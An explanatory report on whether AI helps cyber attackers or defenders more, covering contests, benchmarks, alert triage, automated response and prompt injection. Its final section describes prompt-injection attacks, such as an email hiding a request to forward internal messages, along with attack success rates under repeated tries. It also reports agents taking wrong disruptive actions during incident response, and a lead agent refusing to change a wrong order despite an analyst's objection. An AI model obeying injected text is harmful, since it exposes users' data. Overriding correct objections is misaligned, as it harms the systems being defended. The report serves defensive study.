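Campaigns against real organizations can't show whether AI is better at attack or at defense, because attackers look for weak targets and many victims have no AI defending them. A fairer comparison gives one model both jobs on identical machines. Researchers led by the company Alias Robotics tried this in 2025, and which side did better depended on what counted as a successful defense.

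### Twenty-three live contests

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 contests on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking, before the platform closed its contest service on June 25, 2025. In each contest, two teams received identical copies of a vulnerable Linux machine and had 15 minutes to protect their own copy and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full administrator access to its own team's machine, while the attacker had only the network address of the other team's machine.

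A team earned 100 points for capturing a secret file from an ordinary user's account, 200 for capturing one that required full control, and up to 200 for keeping its own service running. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, usually because neither team captured anything and both services stayed up. Captured files decided only three of the other 11 matches. The researchers therefore based their comparison mainly on what the agents achieved in the 46 team runs.

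| Result | Runs (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attacker captured the user's file | 6 | 13.0% |
| Attacker captured the full-control file | 1 | 2.2% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender also kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal. For the gap between the patching and initial access rates, that probability was 1.9%, below the usual 5% threshold for significance. It was 81% when the defender also had to keep the service available, and 21% when the defender had to keep the attacker out as well.

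### From one repair to no mistakes

Under the loosest criterion, the defender has a best-shot problem, because fixing any one flaw counts as success. Suppose a machine has three flaws and the agent has an independent 23% chance of fixing each. It will fix at least one of them 54% of the time, but all three only about 1% of the time.

Full availability is a weakest-link condition, since a defender loses it by failing one check during the match. Of the 25 defenders that had patched something, 14 didn't meet it. Agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and people had to redirect them. But repairs can't explain all the outages, because 7 of the 21 machines without a patch also lost availability points.

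To keep the attacker out as well, the defender must close every hole that the attacker would find and use. This requirement ruled out four more defenders, but it is still easier to meet than fixing every flaw, because a hole does no harm if the attacker misses it.

Patching a single flaw offered little visible protection. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines where the defender had patched something and 5 of the 21 where it had patched nothing. Patching probably didn't cause the higher break-in rate. Some break-ins may have happened before the patch, and a flaw that is easy for a defender to find is often easy for an attacker to find too.

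The strictest criterion counts 11 machines as failed defenses because they weren't patched, even though they stayed fully available and kept the attacker out. Counting them as successes would raise the defenders' rate from 15% to 39%. Counting every machine that kept the attacker out would raise it to 72%. Depending on the criterion, the same 46 runs can therefore show attackers ahead by 28% to 15% or defenders ahead by 72% to 28%.

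The attackers' results depend just as much on the criterion. Initial access requires only one way in, but full control requires a chain of further steps, and only one attacker completed the chain in the 15 minutes. If both sides have to meet their strictest criterion, the defenders lead by 15.2% to 2.2%.

### Do the contests refute an attacker's advantage?

Balassone and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that AI favors attackers, which they attribute to analyses such as *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025). They say this view is based on the argument that attackers can retry until one exploit works, while defenders need reliability and are slow to make repairs.

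The contests removed some of these disadvantages. A patch took effect immediately on the only machine that needed it. The attacker had one target and 15 minutes, so it couldn't return the next day or look for an easier target. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not apply to real organizations with old systems and slow repairs.

They also describe the results under the stricter criteria as near parity, but the sample is too small to establish that. When the defender has to meet all three conditions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. An experiment would need about 150 runs per side, instead of 46, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points.

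Even the defenders' lead in patching is less certain than it seems. The researchers' test treats the 46 runs as independent, which they call a conservative choice. But both teams in a match had the same kind of machine, and in 16 of the 23 matches either both patched something or neither did. A test that randomly swaps the attack and defense totals within each match raises the probability of a gap this large arising by chance from 1.9% to about 5%. Some machines also appeared in two matches, and grouping those matches together raises the probability to about 13%.

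Patching a flaw is also not equivalent to gaining access. The defender could read and change everything on its machine, while the attacker had to work from outside and needed human help when it struggled to open a remote connection. Alias Robotics also develops the agent software used in the contests, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt it.

### BountyBench

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests attack and defense separately on the same software. It contains 25 real systems with 40 flaws, for which organizations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In the Detect task, an agent must find any one of a system's known flaws and write an exploit for it. In the Exploit task, it receives a description of one flaw and must write a working exploit. In the Patch task, it must change the code so that a prepared exploit fails while the software passes its other checks.

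The researchers published the scores in May 2025. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task. The table shows results for four of the eight agents.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

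o3 was far better at patching than at exploitation when it ran in Codex, but about equally good at both in the researchers' own agent software. The researchers suggest that Codex and Claude Code have an advantage in patching because their tools are designed for reading and editing code. A comparison of attack and defense can therefore depend heavily on the software around the model.

The 90% patch rate was also measured on an easier task than most defenders face. The agent knew which flaw to fix, could succeed on any of three attempts, and had to stop only one prepared exploit. If an agent first had to find the flaw, which it did 12.5% of the time, and then patched 90% of the flaws it found, it would fix the flaw about 11% of the time. It could still leave the system's other flaws open.

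### Stronger models in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm applied a similar design to smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 71.0% of the flaws in the attack test, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding and patching flaws than at exploiting them. In attacks, they kept trying until they had drained the funds. In audits, they sometimes stopped after finding one flaw, which may be enough to steal funds but doesn't complete an audit.

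The attack score didn't carry over to newer cases. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 real thefts that took place after the models' release. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but none of the five agents given the attack task completed a profitable theft in any of the 110 agent-incident pairings. The tests ended on March 8, before more capable models came out in the spring.

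By October, stronger models were often better at attack than at repair. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on the same 209 publicly known memory flaws. An attack succeeded if its input triggered the flaw, and a repair succeeded if the patched program still built and no longer showed signs of the exploit.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
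|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |

GPT-5.5 triggered 40 more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only three more. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more flaws than it triggered, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. On a separate set of five test environments whose flaws had no public solutions, repair scores were higher than attack scores in two and lower in three. Attack and repair had different scoring rules there, so the size of each gap means little.

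Refusals complicate such comparisons. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 9.4% of a set of hacking challenges because it refused 90.6% of the attempts. A low attack score may reflect a model's safeguards more than its ability, and an attacker who gets around those safeguards would have a much more capable model than the score suggests.

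The same study found that extra spending helped attack more than defense. Raising the spending limit per challenge from $0.80 to $2.10 increased DeepSeek v4 Flash's attack score from 76.1% to 86.4%. In an investigation of past intrusions, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased the model's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The tasks were unrelated and the limits differed, so this is only suggestive. But it is consistent with the attack being a search that one more try can complete, whereas the investigation depends on interpreting the evidence correctly.

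### Finding and fixing every flaw

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a defender's whole job. The researchers planted flaws in real open-source programs to create 250 tasks. An agent has an hour to find and fix the flaws without knowing their type, location or number, and the program must still work normally afterward. In results published on November 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate per attempt.

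| Model | Per attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 55.2% |

Claude's errors were strongly correlated, so it tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly. If its attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, at least one of four would have succeeded 99% of the time and all four only 20% of the time. Different models failed on somewhat different tasks, and the three with the highest success rates per attempt together solved 226 of the 250 tasks, compared with 198 for Claude alone.

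GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed on AISI's hardened test network. The two tests used different systems, so this doesn't prove that it is better at attack than at defense. Its repair score may include refusals, which the benchmark counts as failures.

The 79.2% is useful to a defender only if someone can tell which of the four attempts succeeded. The benchmark checks this with hidden tests, but the owner of a real program has no complete list of its flaws.

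Checking only whether a patch stops the original exploit can hide many bad repairs. *PatchBench* (September 2026) found that counting every patch that passed this check as correct overstated the number of correct patches by a factor of 1.83. Atlantis, which won DARPA's competition, stopped 92.0% of the original exploits but correctly solved only 48.4% of the tasks. When Heldt and colleagues tested software after a defender had stopped the original exploit, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 tests, or 18%. Some of those tests examined unfinished work, so this is not the failure rate of final patches.

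Defenders can use attacking agents to find such failures before real attackers do. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one agent attack a pharmacy program with ten known flaws while another used its reports to repair the program. After five rounds, the defense success rate was 90%, with no disruption to the service. In a comparison system where the agents cooperated, repairs disrupted the service in up to 60% of cases. A test that checked only whether the attack had failed would have counted those repairs as successful.

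Sharing information also helped in a later set of live contests. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gave a team's attacker and defender a common map of possible attack routes. In one contest, that team won 52.4% and lost 28.6% of its matches against a team without such guidance. In another, it won 55% and lost 15% against a team whose two agents had separate maps. These scores combine attack and defense, so we can't tell from them which job benefited more.

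## AI detection and response in live networks

The defenders in those contests knew that an opponent was attacking one particular machine. A company's security staff watch thousands of machines, and most of the time none of them has an intruder. The staff have to notice an intrusion before they can decide what to do about it. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, but a wrong response can shut down a working system.

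### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and ten of them are malicious. If a detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises about ten true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 1% of its alerts are real.

This is the base-rate problem, in which most alarms are false when attacks are rare, even if the detector is very accurate. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is therefore the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. In the example, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alert every ten days. To make half of the alerts real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless event in 100,000, a hundredth of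 its present rate.

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 analysts working eight-hour days. Real workloads can be heavier. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI alert handling, reports that security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that watch company networks, often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. The paper cites studies with false-positive rates near 99% and industry reports of 40–45%. Part of the gap may come from whether an alert counts as false when the detection rule correctly spots a suspicious pattern that turns out to have an innocent explanation.

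### One alert can be enough

The defender's odds look better over a whole intrusion. Detection is a best-shot task, so the defender needs to succeed only once, while the intruder has the weakest-link task of staying hidden at every step.

Suppose an intruder takes 32 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of setting off an alert. The detector misses 95% of the steps but still raises at least one alert for 81% of intruders. The table shows what happens when the defender adds a second detector or can't keep up with the alerts.

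| Defender's set-up | Intruders caught |
|---|---|
| One detector, analysts check every alert | 81% |
| Two detectors with independent errors, analysts check every alert | 96% |
| Two detectors that miss the same steps, analysts check every alert | 81% |
| One detector, analysts check one alert in ten | 15% |
| Two detectors with independent errors, analysts check one alert in twenty | 15% |

In the last row, the second detector doubles the number of alerts, but the analysts can still check only as many as before, so they gain nothing from it.

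Independent detectors can also reduce false alarms. If the company in the first example investigates only events that two independent detectors both flag, about one false alarm a day remains, and 91% of the alerts are real. But harmless activity that sets off one detector will often set off another. If this happens one time in ten, 100 false alarms a day remain, and only 9% of the alerts are real.

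Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes detection useless. A simple version would be to investigate a computer only after its third alert of the day. If 1,000 false alarms a day fall at random on 10,000 computers, only one or two computers will reach three, while a computer on which an intruder causes ten malicious events almost certainly will. In practice, false alarms are less evenly spread, since one harmless program can set off the same rule repeatedly. Waiting also gives the intruder more time, and the agents in the PaperCut campaign took over one network in five minutes.

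### How well AI sorts alerts

Triage means deciding which alerts to close and which to escalate for a closer look. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, a model released in April 2025, on triage using four days of recorded network activity that included a multi-stage attack. The model had to search the records for evidence and then close or escalate each of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. The study tried five common ways of organizing the investigation, running each once per alert.

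All five missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%. The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One method closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when they returned something. Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

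All 225 alerts came from one campaign, so a method that missed 40% of them could still have exposed the attack. Even the worst method forwarded 67 alerts, any of which could have led an analyst to the attacker. But nearly all the alerts concerned early scanning of the company's websites. Only two came from the later stage, when the attacker gained wider permissions and detection mattered most, so the best-shot advantage was much weaker there.

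The five methods also tended to miss the same alerts. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed about nine of the 225 attack alerts, but they all missed 26. Escalating every alert flagged by any method would have caught 88% of the attack alerts, but would also have sent analysts 14% of the harmless ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent investigates, another challenges its conclusion and a third decides. With the same model, it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. At those rates, the 1,010 daily alerts in the first example would shrink to about 21, and 45% of them would be real. One analyst could check these in three and a half hours, whereas checking all 1,010 would take 21 people all day. At 11 cents per alert, the AI would cost about $110 a day. Running it on all one million events would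 cost about $109,000, so a cheaper detector has to filter them first.

These rates may not hold elsewhere. In the test sample, two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple filter that escalated only those alerts would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, beating the AI, although nobody could have known that in advance. The new system missed four of the five attack alerts from other stages. A second recorded attack gives better evidence, though the sample is small. In that attack, the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two of 317 harmless ones.

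The extra agents also contribute less to the improvement than the design suggests. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system. The other two agents reduced false alarms from five to one. The investigator was told that a lack of supporting evidence does not make an alert harmless, and this instruction may account for much of the improvement.

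Other tests found the opposite bias. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave models the relevant logs instead of having them search. On records from a DARPA exercise, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both flagged all five attacks, but GPT-5 also flagged 8% of the 145 harmless log segments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80%. Llama 4 Maverick raised no false alarms on 21 harmless segments from the researchers' own machines, but flagged 17% of those from the DARPA exercise. Because error rates vary with the data, a security team has to measure a model's error rates on its own network before relying on them.

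### When the response does the damage

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

Martin (2026) summarizes the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's tools get a clear signal of success, because an exploit works or the malware contacts the attacker. Defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A patch can take down the VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use to work remotely, and a new firewall rule can break part of the business, so a defensive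 action can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

The argument is strongest for breaking in. Once inside, an attacker also lacks a clear signal, because they can't see whether they have set off an alert to the security team. Chismon lists avoiding detection among the attacker's technical problems, but success at it is hard to confirm.

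Some evidence suggests that AI responds badly to attacks even when it detects them well. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) put four models in charge of simulated incidents in which an attacker moved from a phishing email toward stealing data. Each model handled 40 incidents and could disconnect computers, block websites and reset accounts. Whenever a model acted, it correctly identified the real threat, but it usually acted against something harmless as well.

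| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Share of the incidents it acted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |

Barnes credits Claude with better judgment because it took a wrong action in only 45% of all incidents. Based on the last column, a simpler explanation may be that Claude acted less often. When it acted, it made mistakes about as often as the others, and in 15 incidents it did nothing to stop the attacker. It also waited much longer than GPT-5.2 before its first action, apparently with little benefit.

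Much stronger models have come out since this test in January. Some of the evidence also contained text planted to mislead the agents, so they might have made fewer errors in ordinary incidents.

A team of agents can also respond wrongly when one of them has identified the problem correctly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which an analyst agent correctly identified which of two network gateways an attacker had compromised. The lead agent had ordered the other gateway isolated and refused to change the order. The final record still named the wrong gateway, despite the analyst's objection.

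Removing an intruder completely is harder than noticing one. A single alert can reveal an intruder, but the defender then has to find every stolen password and hidden way back in, so the best-shot task becomes a weakest-link one. In *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eleven models gathered enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of the attack actions detectable from the logs. A model that found each of an intruder's footholds at that rate, independently of the others, would find all of five footholds less than 2% of the time.

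### Actions that are cheap to undo

Chismon's post gives defenders five factors for judging how risky it is to automate an action: reach (how many systems it touches), impact (how much harm a mistake would do), criticality (how important the affected systems are), predictability (how sure anyone can be of the result) and reversibility (how easily someone could undo it).

These factors determine how accurate an alert must be to justify an automatic response. Suppose acting on a real alert prevents $100,000 of damage. The costs in the table are invented.

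| Automatic response | Cost if the alert is false | Chance of a real attack needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Make one user log in again | $20 | 0.02% |
| Disconnect one laptop for an hour | $200 | 0.2% |
| Shut down the company's VPN for a day | $200,000 | 67% |

About 1% of the alerts from the detector in the first example are real. That is enough to justify the first two responses, though staff would probably not tolerate 1,000 needless disconnections a day. At the rates measured above, AI triage would cut those to about 12 a day. But the remaining alerts would still be only 45% likely to be real, which is too low to justify shutting down the VPN without asking anyone.

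When an AI system disconnects a laptop from the network by mistake, it does little harm only if someone can reconnect the laptop soon, say within the hour. The same mistake may do far more harm if the laptop belongs to a surgeon in the middle of an operation, or if nobody notices until Monday. Reversing the error in time therefore depends on people noticing it as well as on having a way to undo it.

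Human approval is the usual safeguard for disruptive actions. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes interim guidance from August that organizations should choose an agent's level of autonomy before anything else. The agent can be limited to making suggestions, act with a person approving each step, or act alone, and the more freely it acts, the stronger the other controls must be. A fast attack may not leave time for approval, so a defender can let the AI take a reversible step at once, such as disconnecting the laptop, while a person decides what to do about the VPN.

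Requiring approval doesn't stop attacks that the AI has dismissed, because there is no action to approve. Spot checks can find these attacks but take a lot of work. In the first example, Tsegai and colleagues' system would wrongly close about one malicious alert every three days, and staff would have to recheck some 3,200 closed alerts to find it. A better remedy is to require stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. Tsegai and colleagues' system made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

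### The UK's Cyber Shield

The NCSC is trying to move to automatic defense in stages. On July 7, 2026, it published plans for Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, with "red" agents probing the systems and "blue" agents defending them. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, wants the capability to be operational within five years.

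The agents would first identify flaws and threats and only later move on to automated repair, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. Mistakes in the first stage would do less harm, since a wrong finding wastes someone's time but a wrong repair can stop a power station's computers. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* notes that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not.

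The program also follows a "test, iterate, scale" approach, beginning with network defenders in government and critical sectors. Suppose an automated fix breaks one system in twenty. A trial on 100 systems would reveal the problem more than 99% of the time and break about five of them, whereas installing the fix on 10,000 systems at once would break about 500. The trial works only if its systems resemble the rest, because a fix that fails only on one old type of hospital computer will pass a trial that doesn't include that type.

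Each organization would keep control of the agents on its own network. That should help with Chismon's factors, because the organization knows best which of its systems are critical and how to restore them. Local control also limits how far one bad decision can spread, unless many organizations run the same model and it makes the same mistake in each.

SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) reports that the NCSC lists reliable and explainable AI among six capabilities the program needs. Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio told the magazine that old equipment and slow patching will keep defense from operating at machine speed. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, another security company, objected that most organizations suffer breaches because they neglect the basics, and would do better to focus on patching, monitoring and access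 control. Chismon, who considers safe autonomous defense an unsolved problem, similarly recommends that organizations keep improving security "the traditional way" for now and start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarizing threat reports for human analysts.

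## Prompt injection: when the AI agent is the weak point

Even an AI that only summarizes threat reports reads text that an attacker may have written. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an AI agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model on September 1, gives the example of an email with a hidden request to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked for it.

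The agent already has the access it needs for its work, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or break into the network. The user may not have to make a mistake either. Cross (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

Database designers solved a similar problem long ago by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a customer's name as a command. A language model receives both as one stream of text and has to work out which parts to obey. The best models usually get this right, but the defender still has a weakest-link problem because a single hostile text that fools the agent can be enough for an attack to succeed.

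### From one try to a hundred

Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, measured how much an attacker's odds improve with repeated tries. A single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, worked 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten tries and 63% with a hundred.

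The table compares these and later results with how often at least one try would succeed if the tries were independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's system card of February 5, 2026, come from a test in which the agent operates a computer through its screen. The last three rows come from the September card. The tests differ, so the table isn't a reliable record of progress.

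| Model | One try | Several tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen use | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

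A simple explanation fits all three figures for Opus 4.5. If each try had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the test scenarios and no chance in the rest, attackers would succeed 4.7% of the time with one try, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Real scenarios surely vary more than that. Still, the gap between 63% and the 99% expected if every try had an independent 4.7% chance means that failed attacks were clustered, either because some scenarios were much harder than others or because attacks that failed once kept failing for the same reason.

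Opus 4.6 is a more extreme case. On the screen test, the 200 attempts did only as well as eight independent attempts would have. In a coding test, the model resisted all 200 attempts, so an average of the two settings would be a poor guide to either.

The gap is much harder to see in the Fable 5.1 row. At such low rates, fifteen tries are nearly fifteen times as likely to succeed as one, even if only a few scenarios are vulnerable. Gray Swan's attacks also succeeded only five times in 7,124 attempts, and rounding the single-try rate to 0.1% could explain the whole difference between 1.0% and 1.5%.

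Single-try rates also depend on who is trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Opus 4.5 was far below the 4.7% in the earlier test, probably in part because a contest counts everybody's clumsy first attempts.

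### When a better average changes little

A coding test in Anthropic's September card shows that lowering the average attack success rate can provide little protection. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with and without its injection filters, which check incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model | Successful tries, no filters | Scenarios breached, no filters | Successful tries, with filters | Scenarios breached, with filters |
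|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the filters cut the success rate of a single attempt by four fifths, but an attacker with 200 tries would have hijacked the agent in every scenario, with or without the filters.

Filters did more against an older, weaker version of the attacker. They lowered its success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.3% to 2.1% and the number of breached scenarios from 31 to 18 out of 40. If every try had an independent 2.1% chance of success, 200 tries per scenario would have breached about 39 scenarios, so the remaining successes were concentrated in fewer than half of them. Nine scenarios were not breached even without filters, which means the filters fully protected 13 more during the test. Whether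 a particular company would get the same protection depends on which scenarios its own tasks resemble.

The Fable 5.1 results also show a weak link that Anthropic itself added. To prevent misuse, its safeguards pass requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the tests without filters, the stronger attacker succeeded only on requests that the older model answered, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered directly. Part of this difference may be due to selection, because the safeguards could have sent the most dangerous attacks to the older model. But an agent that switches between models can be only as hard to hijack as the model that is answering.

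### Rates for the latest models

Fable 5.1 did much better when it operated a computer through its screen. The attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 tries, once in each of two scenarios out of 14. Against Opus 5, the attacker succeeded five times, always in the same scenario. Opus 5 therefore had the worse average, but a persistent attacker would have succeeded in fewer scenarios. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

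In a web browsing test, Fable 5.1 faced ten attack attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Of the 1,100 attempts, 29 succeeded, across ten scenarios. With all of Anthropic's safeguards on, none succeeded, but that result is compatible with up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios being vulnerable. The attacks were also developed against an older model, so an attacker who targeted the protected agent directly might do better.

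The same model can look worse when the attacks improve. In July, The Decoder reported a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after fifteen tries on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September card, the rate was 4.8%. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, which probably explains most of the increase.

OpenAI reports higher rates, from different tests. In August, attacks hidden in material that agents read succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 0.05% for attacks that a user typed in directly, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. According to Cross, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of hidden attacks in October, so 2.87% succeeded. At that rate, an attacker would have a 25% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries and a 95% chance in a hundred.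 The true chances are probably lower if some scenarios are much harder than others, as they seem to have been for Opus 4.5, but they could be higher for an attacker who learned from each failure.

Few developers publish enough about their injection tests for outsiders to check the results. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for models from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic showed how attackers' success rate grew with the number of tries, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, covered in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026).

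### How many tries does a real attacker get?

Anthropic regards its hardest tests as much easier for the attacker than real life. Gray Swan's attacker had trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that someone will notice the attack.

A company benefits much more from a more resistant model if it also blocks people who keep trying to hijack its agent. Suppose each hostile email has a 2% chance of hijacking the agent and a 10% chance of getting the sender blocked for good. The earlier formula for attacks that risk exposure gives the sender about a 17% chance of success. If a better model halves the chance of a hijack per email, the sender's chance of success falls to 9%. Without blocking, the same improvement would only lower the chance of success over 200 emails from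 98% to 87%.

However, attackers can practice where the victim won't see their failed attempts, by subscribing to a popular agent or downloading an open model. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded eight times against Fable 5.1, not counting those that succeeded against the older models used in its place. Such practice is less useful when the victim's agent has unusual instructions or tools, and a developer may notice a customer who repeatedly attacks its model.

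Attackers can also target many people once each. At a success rate of 1%, an email sent to a thousand inboxes hijacks ten agents on average, and blocking the sender afterward doesn't undo that. If all thousand people use the same agent with similar settings, the agents' errors will be correlated, so the email may work on nearly all of them or on none. An attacker who has tested the email beforehand will have a good idea of which outcome to expect.

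Someone who emails a prompt injection often can't see what happened. If there is no response, the agent may have resisted the injection or never opened the email. But when the goal is to steal data, the data's arrival clearly shows that the attack worked. If ten of a thousand emails succeed, the attacker doesn't need to know why the other 990 failed.

Some public evidence is encouraging. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discussed a challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to hijack an assistant running on Opus 4.6 failed. If future attempts were like those, their success rate would almost certainly be below one in 2,000. Willison still advises against using such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

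### Limiting what the agent can do

A company can also prepare for the agent to be fooled. To steal customer records through an email assistant, an attacker needs the agent to read outside email, open the records and send them somewhere. The company can stop the theft by removing any one of these steps. If the software around the model blocks all messages to unapproved addresses, a hijacked agent can't email the records to the attacker, however many tries the attacker gets. If the company relied on the model alone, keeping the chance of a hijack below 5% over 200 hostile emails would require a model that is fooled by no more than about one in 3,900.

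A block on an agent's actions has to work even when the model is fooled. A mail server that rejects emails to strangers does this, whereas a model told not to send them may follow the attacker's text instead. Microsoft's FIDES applies this principle to the data an agent handles, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It uses information flow control, which tracks where data came from and applies fixed rules to where it may go.

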